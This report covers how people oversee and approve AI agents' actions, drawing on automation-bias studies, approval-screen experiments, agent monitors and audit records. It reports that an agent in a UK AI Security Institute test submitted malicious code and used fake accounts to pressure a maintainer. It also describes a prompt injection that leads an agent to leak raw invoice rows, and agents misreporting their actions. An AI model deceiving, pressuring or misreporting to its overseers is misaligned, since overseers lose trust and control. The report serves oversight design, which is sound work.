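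Approvers can also introduce bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The team chose recruitment and lending because AI already supports decisions in both fields. The professionals were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. An employer can't rely on recruiters to catch discrimination by reviewing an agent's rejections one at a time, and would do better to test the agent's ranking across many applicants.

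NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports a more encouraging result. Human recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer to women and men than the AI's own lists, and recruiters working with the AI produced the fairest lists. Outcomes were also fairer when recruiters deliberated more. The recruiters' task may partly explain the difference. After seeing the AI's recommendations, they searched for more candidates themselves, so they could compare the two. An approver who can only accept or refuse can't make such a comparison unless the organization gives them the time and access to do so.

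Some studies have found no automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People given a prediction from an algorithm followed it no more closely than others followed the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination, but the two earlier experiments gave the same result. The experiments tested whether people trust algorithms more than experts. People could trust both too much, and an approver who accepts a colleague's summary without reading it is no safer than one who does the same with an agent's.

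*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which a chatbot interviewed patients in advance and prepared an assessment for the specialist. A classifier trained to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot did little better than chance, which suggests that the specialists did not simply adopt its assessments. However, they were about to see the patients themselves, and that may be the best protection against doing so. Most approvers of an agent's actions lack this protection because they never meet the supplier or the job applicant.

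### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

All of these studies concern advice, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing an agent that did the work itself. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

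Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers whether they were sure would have caught few of these failures.

Most of them had not been idle. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking went wrong:

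- In 23 cases it stayed general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5 cases people tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5 cases they produced a result that exposed the defect and didn't recognize it.
- In 4 cases they recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the hidden defect was that the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but only someone who thinks of refunds would try it. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the defect. In the payment case, a manager could open the invoice, compare it with the order, recalculate the tax and still approve the fraudulent payment, because none of those checks covers the account number.

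The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. The share of defects fixed also varied from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another, so the 39 per cent describes these defects and not the general rate at which people catch agents' errors.

### Whether accountability makes people check

A common proposal is to make approvers answerable for what they sign, and some evidence supports it. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of simulated flight and told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

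Imposing accountability worked less well with professionals. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their decisions every day, so an experimenter's announcement may have added little. The same would be true of a finance manager whose name is already on every payment.

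Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the psychological research and concluded that accountability promotes careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and entitled to ask for an explanation. People should not know the audience's views, because they tend to conform to them when they do. The audience should also ask how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out.

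Many companies ask a manager about an approval only after a loss, when the manager has every reason to defend it. The person asking is often a finance director who has complained all quarter about late payments, so the manager knows which answer the director wants. It is better for an internal auditor to pick a few approvals each month, including ones that went well, and ask the manager what they checked and why. The manager should know about these interviews from the start.

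Judging approvers by outcomes is especially misleading when errors are rare. A manager who approves everything without reading it will be right almost every time, while one who phones the supplier to check may still lose the company €48,000 if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's phone line. If the company reprimands only the second manager, it punishes the better approver, and others will learn to refuse anything unusual or find someone else to sign.

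The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on whether feedback helps approvers. Participants completed three tasks and then saw how their code had done. In the next three tasks, they fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first three. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group went without feedback. One participant also said that the results had made them suspect a trap. Still, telling approvers what happened to the actions they approved takes little effort, and most approvers never hear unless something goes badly wrong.

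### Expertise in the work, not in AI

In the coding study, people who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. The advanced and beginner groups had only seven and six people, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but the trend matches the radiologists' results. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organization that appoints its keenest AI users as approvers is therefore probably selecting for the wrong skill. The payment agent's approver needs to know how invoice fraud works.

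*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 resident doctors in breast imaging, found a stronger effect of training. The more senior residents' odds of automation bias were about a tenth of the juniors'. That difference is probably too large to rely on, because the study had so few doctors and used written cases instead of images.

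Warning people about automation bias helps somewhat. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, and Skitka tested a similar measure with 144 students. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them, followed fewer, 2.59, but that is still more than four in ten, and the training did not reduce errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

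Expertise also fades when people stop using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing automated systems wears away the abilities that oversight depends on. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the routine work that prepared them for those cases. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that their own coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, a finance manager could match a batch of invoices by hand every month, and would then also notice if suppliers' invoices had started to look different.

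### Authority to refuse

An approver who can't refuse is only recording someone else's decision. An approver's formal authority is easy to write down, with the actions and amounts they may approve, its start and end dates, and the name of a deputy, but it is harder to make sure they can refuse in practice. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override an AI.

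The guidance should include examples of good refusals and make clear that doubt is reason enough to refuse. In the payment case, it might read: "If the account has changed and you haven't reached the supplier on a number we already had, refuse." The manager then doesn't need to prove fraud. The refusal should stand unless someone with higher authority overrules it under their own name, which protects the manager and tends to make the senior person more careful.

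Refusing also has to be practical. If a refusal requires a two-page form and an approval takes one click, tired people will approve. An approver needs access to information that would justify a refusal, such as the history of the supplier's file, and permission to spend company time on a phone call.

### Independence from the people who benefit

Under separation of duties, an old accounting rule, no one person should control a transaction from start to finish. An agent makes the rule harder to apply, because it combines tasks that used to belong to several employees. For the €48,000 payment, the manufacturer should rule out at least these:

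| Person | Problem if they approve |
|---|---|
| The employee who gave the agent the task | They control both the request and the payment |
| The administrator who sets the agent's approval rules | They can loosen a rule and then approve what it lets through |
| The clerk who changed the supplier's bank details | They would be checking their own change |
| The buyer waiting for the next delivery | They gain if the supplier gets its money quickly |

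Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about incentives, arguing that the overseer should be someone who doesn't benefit when the output goes through. Many agents don't meet this condition, because the user who wants the task done also answers the approval prompts. That is tolerable when a programmer's own files are at stake, but if the agent can change systems that customers depend on, a colleague from another team should approve the release.

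A small company may not have enough people to separate duties fully. If the owner's assistant runs the agent and the owner approves its actions, the owner should also get the bank statement directly from the bank, not through the agent or the assistant. This separation is weaker, but no one in the company except the owner can then both make a payment and hide it.

### When a second signature helps

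Adding a second approver can catch more errors, but this depends almost entirely on the two approvers checking separately. The AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately when it comes from remote biometric identification.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careful approver catches 60 per cent of bad payments. If a second approver is just as good and checks independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and catch 84 per cent. If the second approver instead sees the first signature, relaxes, and catches only 20 per cent of what the first one missed, together they catch 68 per cent. If the first approver also relaxes, because someone else will be checking, and catches only half of the bad payments, the pair catches 60 per cent, the same as one careful approver working alone.

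Skitka's study of 144 students came close to that last case. Forty-eight students worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. Pairs made as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. The study did not test independent checking, because the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve and the pair watched one screen together. These conditions resemble an office where the second signatory has other work to do and can see the first signature. Skitka also cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes of light in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

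Hospitals have far more experience with double-checking, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double-check, only 36 (1 per cent) got an independent one. In 92.5 per cent of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose. Where the rules required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and fewer errors.

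In the same study, however, errors were less likely when double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it. They may have asked for help when they had a real doubt, which would have given their colleague something specific to look for. But the study was observational, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018) supports double-checking more directly. The researchers planted mistakes in simulated emergencies. Nurses working with a second checker noticed a wrong dose 33 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those without one. For a wrong vial, the rates were 100 and 54 per cent. The trial was small, and nurses probably check more seriously in a simulation than on a busy ward. Together with the observational study, it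 suggests that a second check can work, but that hospitals mostly don't do it in the way that works.

For the payment agent, a second signature is worthwhile for a few large payments that nobody can reverse. The second approver should get the request without seeing the first one's answer, and should preferably check something different. One person could check the invoice against the delivery while the other phones the supplier about the account. If they do the same check on the same screen, they are likely to miss the same thing. The second person's time also has to come out of the daily budget for approvals, or the extra work will make both approvers rush and check less carefully.

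Two signatures are also meant to make fraud by employees harder, since a dishonest manager then needs an accomplice. They can do this even if they catch few honest mistakes. But a company that introduced them to prevent fraud shouldn't treat them as evidence that two people examined each payment.

### Limits on volume, breaks and rotation

The approver's daily budget limits how many requests a person can answer in a day, but not how many in a row. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, detection fell as the session went on, so it makes sense to cap each session too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. They base this on research into automation and fatigue in other fields and haven't tested the measures with agents, so nobody can give a well-founded length for sessions or breaks. A manufacturer could start with 15 individual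 sign-offs per session and adjust the number once it knows how its own approvers perform.

Time per decision matters more than the number of decisions. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is time spent repairing the defect, so making everyone wait ten minutes wouldn't double the detection rate. But a schedule that allows only six minutes for such a task leaves little time to find a defect.

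Alertness may also wear off quickly after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a warning email after an incident will have little effect by the following week, and organizations need measures that don't depend on people staying alarmed.

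One drawback of rotating approvers is that someone new to the payment queue won't know, for example, that a certain supplier always invoices in two parts, and may refuse good payments or approve odd ones. The company can limit these mistakes by rotating among three or four trained people, changing over at the start of a day instead of in the middle of a case, and leaving each open question with the person who raised it. Rotation also makes collusion less likely, because no approver deals with the same requester for years.

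### Pressure to approve

Deadlines are the most common pressure on approvers. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their attitude under time pressure was "I just need to get it done". In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one about 7 per cent of the time, with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. A company that counts only wrong approvals might therefore conclude that rushing does no harm.

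Organizations create some of these deadlines themselves. If the agent sends its requests at 15:40 and the bank's cut-off for same-day transfers is 16:00, the manager has twenty minutes to review the whole queue. The agent could just as easily submit them in the morning. The company should have a rule that payments that still arrive late go out the next day, and it should accept an occasional late fee so that the manager has time to review them properly.

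Quotas do similar damage. A target such as "answer 95 per cent of requests within ten minutes" makes an approver who phones a supplier to check a request look like a poor performer. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. A target for refusals would be no better, because approvers would meet it by refusing harmless payments. The person who decides how much work the agents get should monitor the length of the queue, rather than the approver.

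Pressure from managers is harder to deal with because much of it is informal and leaves no record. If a director calls to say that the machine parts are urgent, the approver should be able to ask for the request in writing and add it to the case. Many directors will then drop the request. If the director is right about the urgency, the written request shows why the payment got priority, but the call to the supplier is still necessary.

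An agent can put pressure on people too. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

Training could also create less dramatic pressure on approvers. Mitchell and colleagues warn, without claiming to have observed it, that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. A deployer can't see how the model was trained, but it can limit how the agent reaches the approver. All requests should arrive through the approval gate, never by email or chat, and a request that the manager has already refused should be marked as a repeat, with the earlier reason attached.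 After a second refusal, the request should go to a different person or stop. If a colleague writes to vouch for the supplier's new account, the manager should phone that colleague as well, because the message could have come from the agent or from whoever sent Monday's email.

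## Deciding what the approver sees

An approver with the right skills, enough time and the authority to refuse will still approve a bad action if nothing on the screen shows what is wrong with it. Many approval prompts show only the next step. Listing everything the agent has done so far may not help, because the approver then has to find the one line that matters.

### A harmless step in a forbidden task

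In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". One document the agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has permitted the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name, report.csv, is ordinary. The file contains what the user said not to send, but an approver who sees only this step has no reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which people can recognize only by connecting the proposed action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. Displaying the recipient's name more prominently would help approvers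 catch that kind of local violation, but it wouldn't show them what report.csv contains.

The €48,000 payment has the same problem, since its warning sign is Monday's change to the supplier's file.

A command's effects can also be hidden in another file. Zhong and colleagues point out that "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but anyone who approves it approves whatever code the script contains.

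### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

To deal with cumulative violations, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate recorder instead of the agent's description. If the arguments change after the review, the software checks them again.
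- Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the history that bears on it.
- Keep every claim checkable. Each statement links to the events that support it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

In the invoice example, the screen shows "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" just above the buttons, and also shows that sending the file would transfer it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the statement with "summary totals only".

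The wording needs care because totals are also calculated from raw rows. An approver could read the same sentence about a good summary and refuse the summary, or learn to ignore the sentence. "The attachment contains raw invoice rows" would be harder to misread.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, six about harmless actions and six about actions that broke the user's restrictions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

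| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | The description and the tool's arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | The arguments, the user's instruction and all events in order of time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
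| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means that people found the task more demanding.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell from 55.0 per cent with the conventional prompt to 32.5 per cent with the log, but people took more than twice as long and found the work much harder. The log screen added the user's instruction and the agent's history together, so the study can't show how much each helped.

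People also refused slightly more harmless actions as the screens showed more information, refusing 10 of 120 with the conventional prompt and 17 with the ledger. An organization should look at both kinds of error, because a screen that led people to refuse every action would have an unsafe approval rate of zero.

The comparison between the log and the ledger is less certain. The two screens differed only in how they arranged the same facts. People approved 39 unsafe actions with the log and 29 with the ledger, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. But only 20 people used each screen, so a few unusually careful volunteers could have produced that gap. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. Under their statistical model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect lies between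 a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95 per cent credible interval). The ledger probably helps, but it may make no difference or do slight harm.

People were about five seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7 per cent compared with 76.7), but this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

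An organization therefore has good reason to show the approver the instruction, the arguments and the history, but a weaker reason to arrange them around the action's consequence.

### Where the ledger failed

Some violations depended on a chain of steps, such as when an agent copies raw rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a chart and pastes the chart into a slide. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions of this kind with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The ledger looked better in tasks with 12 steps, with 13 unsafe approvals out of 60 compared with 20 for the log, but these groups are small and overlap.

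Another weakness is that the study assumed the statements on the screen were correct, when in real use software has to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from. When an agent writes a file, the monitor records everything the agent used to make it, and everything those sources were made from. Before a consequential action, it returns "unknown" if this history is incomplete, "violation" if the combined effect breaks the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

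In a test with 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, the monitor caught 107 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations when the log was complete, but only 51 when part of the log was missing. An approver who trusts the statement would probably approve many of the violations it misses, and nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

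The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, the number of attacks that led one test agent to do something unauthorized fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 of 120 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software decide clear cases and sending the "unknown" ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. That seems a good use of an approver's limited time.

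### More confidence without more accuracy

A better display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

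In the opening study, people supervised the agent with its existing display, which describes each step in text and adds summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants complained that the display was long and repetitive, and some had concerns about the agent's work but decided not to check it.

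The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. People correctly judged 9 of 23 faulty results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only weak evidence. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and that kind of error is much harder to see in a flowchart than the plan is.

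For the final study, the team built a display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully, as participants judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. They found errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old display. All these figures are imprecise because the study had so few participants. Still, an organization that judged the new display by speed and its approvers' confidence would have considered it a clear success.

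Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. They had added the ticks by hand to imitate a future automatic system, and deliberately based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

### Facts from the log instead of the agent's summary

An approver needs to know whether the text on the screen comes from the agent or from a separate record of what it did. A tired person would rather read an agent's fluent summary than a list of tool calls, but the summary can be wrong. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies was ordering a pizza with extras and read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two.

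The risk is greater during an attack, because someone who takes control of an agent through a planted instruction can also influence how the agent describes its actions. The approver may then be reading the attacker's explanation of a payment the attacker set up.

Adding reliable facts beside that explanation may not be enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests an approval card built from trusted facts on several simulated approvers, one of which decides from the agent's text whenever the screen shows any. The card protected this approver only when the screen did not show the agent's explanation. That result follows almost directly from the simulated approver's rule, and most people would look at both texts at least some of the time. But an approver on the fortieth request of the day may well read the agent's fluent explanation and skip the card.

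*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a plain-language summary of the action and a panel that explains why the agent wants to take it. The summary is a good idea, but the agent doesn't have to write it. The harness can fill in a template from the action's arguments and the company's records: "Pay €48,000 to an account added to this supplier's file yesterday."

The agent's reasons have some value, because an odd reason can be a sign that someone has misled the agent. They can go in a collapsed panel, clearly labelled as the agent's own account. For irreversible payments, it would be safer to leave the reasons off the approval screen and keep them for investigators.

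Facts from a log have limits too. If the agent typed "verified by phone" into the supplier's file, an independent log proves that the agent typed those words, but not that anyone phoned. The screen should therefore show who entered each fact. Most finance managers who saw "Verified by phone (entered by the payment agent)" would call the supplier to check.

### Choices the agent doesn't mention

Even an accurate list of actions may hide the fact that the agent made a choice its user would have wanted to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, present AgentMonBench, a set of tests for AI monitors that read an agent's work and point out decisions for a person to check. All the tests concern software. They have three parts, with 100 examples in each:

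- SpecGAP removes rules from a project's documentation. The monitor has to find rules that the code follows but the document no longer mentions.
- SilentSwap changes five behaviours in a project without making its existing tests fail. For instance, a program that accepted only exact answers might now accept similar ones.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision.

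Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors on 100 FeedbackTrace sessions. Given the plain session records, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 sessions, depending on the model. When a program first grouped related requests, actions and results, the range rose to 37 to 61. The researchers ran every model with reasoning off or set low, so better results are probably possible. Even so, monitors like these would often fail to show an approver the evidence for the choice that mattered.

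False alarms are the other difficulty. In a separate test on 100 sessions, half of which needed the user's attention, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent of those that did but also 84 per cent of those that didn't, even with the grouped records. An approver would soon ignore its warnings. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16 per cent of the sessions that needed no attention, but missed nearly half of those that did.

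Sun and colleagues also added evidence reviews to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and ran it with and without them on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one task, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't state whether accuracy mattered more than recall, the share of the target cases that the classifier finds. Without the review, the agent chose a setting with 80 per cent accuracy and 33 per cent recall over one with 70 per cent accuracy and 100 per cent recall. It explained only afterwards that it had assumed accuracy mattered more. With the review, it asked the user before choosing.

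In another task, a new setting scored 90 out of 120 and the existing one 86. The agent recommended the new setting without reporting that some of its extra training data came from the examples used to score it. With reviews on, the agent traced the data, reported the leak and kept the existing setting. Each task had only one run with reviews and one without, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how often a review would solve it.

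This is a strong argument for listing the agent's assumptions on the approval screen. If two purchase orders matched the €48,000 invoice, the finance manager should see that the agent chose one of them. But an empty list should read "no assumptions detected", without a green tick, because the monitor may have missed them.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The case did not involve an AI agent, but it shows that an approval screen can fail even when it contains the right information.

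The trader checked one field that normally showed the basket's total value. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator of banks' financial soundness, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders could not override. The rest were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down.

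The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. Instead of giving the total, it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

The hard blocks removed orders worth $248 billion. The trader then had to confirm the rest in a last pop-up, which correctly showed their value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK", then noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after placing them. By then the system had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the Bank of England puts the two regulators' combined fines at £61.6 million.

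The FCA criticized the pop-up for mixing hard blocks with soft warnings and for letting traders override hundreds of warnings they hadn't read. Forcing traders to scroll through the warnings would have been a poor remedy, since people can scroll without reading. One line at the top showing the total value would have been far better than 711 lines about individual limits.

But the final pop-up did show the total, and the trader still approved the order. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped it whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and London got one 11 days after the error.

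An agent's user has usually written down what they want, so the screen can show that request ("sell $58 million") beside the proposed action ("this order sells $196 billion"). The trading software couldn't make this comparison because it had only the trader's mistaken entry.

### A checklist for the approval screen

The table applies the checklist to the invented payment. Everything in it should fit on one screen without scrolling.

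| What to show | Example for the €48,000 payment | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | "Pay all invoices due this week that match a purchase order" | The user's message, word for word |
| The exact arguments | Supplier, amount, full account number, invoice number | The tool call that the harness is holding |
| The combined effect | "Sends €48,000 to an account that replaced the supplier's usual one on Monday" | Independent logs and the history of the supplier's file |
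| Reversibility | "Hard to recover once the bank has sent it" | The organization's own classification of actions |
| Evidence gaps | "No record of a call to the supplier" | Checks that found nothing or could not run |
| Ways to respond | Refuse, ask for more, change, approve | The harness |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests showing reversibility by colour, with green for actions that are easy to undo and red for irreversible ones. Words are safer, because a hurried approver may take green to mean that the action is correct. Wording such as "You can cancel this until 16:00" also gives the approver a deadline.

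The simplest systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed offer only "allow" and "deny". Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to suggest an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. A finance manager who doubts a payment but can't prove anything is wrong needs a button such as "Ask for more", which keeps the payment on hold while someone phones the supplier. Without it, the manager has to either refuse a payment that is probably fine or approve it despite the doubt.

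If the manager changes an argument, such as the account to be paid, the harness should recalculate the combined effect and show it before anything runs, because the change makes it a different action. The screen should also show what happens if nobody answers. The software should save the screen as the manager saw it, including any gaps and warnings, because an investigator can't reliably reconstruct it later from the payment data alone.

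## Writing the record of a sign-off

Once a finance manager clicks "approve" on a payment, the approval screen disappears, and anyone who asks about the payment later has only the record. Many logs contain whatever was easy for the software to record. It is better to work out what people will ask later and then choose fields that answer those questions.

*Brain API* (2026), a design for a service that controls agents' actions, tests records by counting how many of six questions an auditor might ask can be answered from the record alone. Its own records were enough to answer all six, while an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests was enough to answer two. The comparison favors its design, because two of the questions concern alternatives that an ordinary checker never receives. Any organization can run the same kind of test on its own approval log before it needs the answers.

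Logging more events doesn't necessarily help. Janssen argues that a record can establish a fact only if it contains the relation that fact depends on. A million entries reading "payment sent, 14:02, permitted" don't connect the payment to anyone who had the authority and the time to stop it. The argument is convincing but rests on logic alone for now, since Janssen has planned an experiment with expert panels but hasn't reported results.

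### The fields and the questions they answer

| Group | Field | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Verified account and name | Who answered? |
| | Person, fixed rule or automated check | Did a human decide at all? |
| | Role, limit, dates and any delegation | Could this person approve this action at that moment? |
| | Who gave the agent its task | Did one person both request and approve it? |
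| Action | Tool and exact arguments | What did they approve? |
| | Versions of agent, model and harness | Which software proposed it? |
| | Policy version and the rule that applied | Why did this action need a sign-off? |
| Information | Copy or fingerprint of the screen | What could the approver have known? |
| | Evidence opened, and checks made elsewhere | What did they look into? |
| Decision | Approved, edited, refused, expired or cancelled | How did the request end? |
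| | Reason | What did the approver rely on? |
| Conditions | Times of request, display and decision | How long did they have it in front of them? |
| | Requests waiting | Was there a backlog? |
| | Approvals already given that session | Might they have been tired? |
| | Deadline | Were they in a hurry? |
| | Earlier refusals of the same request | Had someone already objected? |

The approver's identity should come from the login. Fruxon's *Approval Auditing*, the documentation of a platform for running agents, describes software that takes the approver's name from the authenticated session, never from the text of the request, where a program could enter any name. If an approval request goes out through a chat service such as Slack, Fruxon accepts an answer only from the participant assigned to approve it.

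The record needs a separate field for whether a person made the decision. In *Write an audit approval after an ephemeral HITL decision*, a code example from the agent framework Agno, a script confirms the tool call by itself, and the software then writes an audit entry with the status "approved". This is only a convenience for the demonstration, and Agno tells developers to collect a real person's answer and authenticate whoever gives it. But the status would be "approved" in either case, so it doesn't show whether a person decided.

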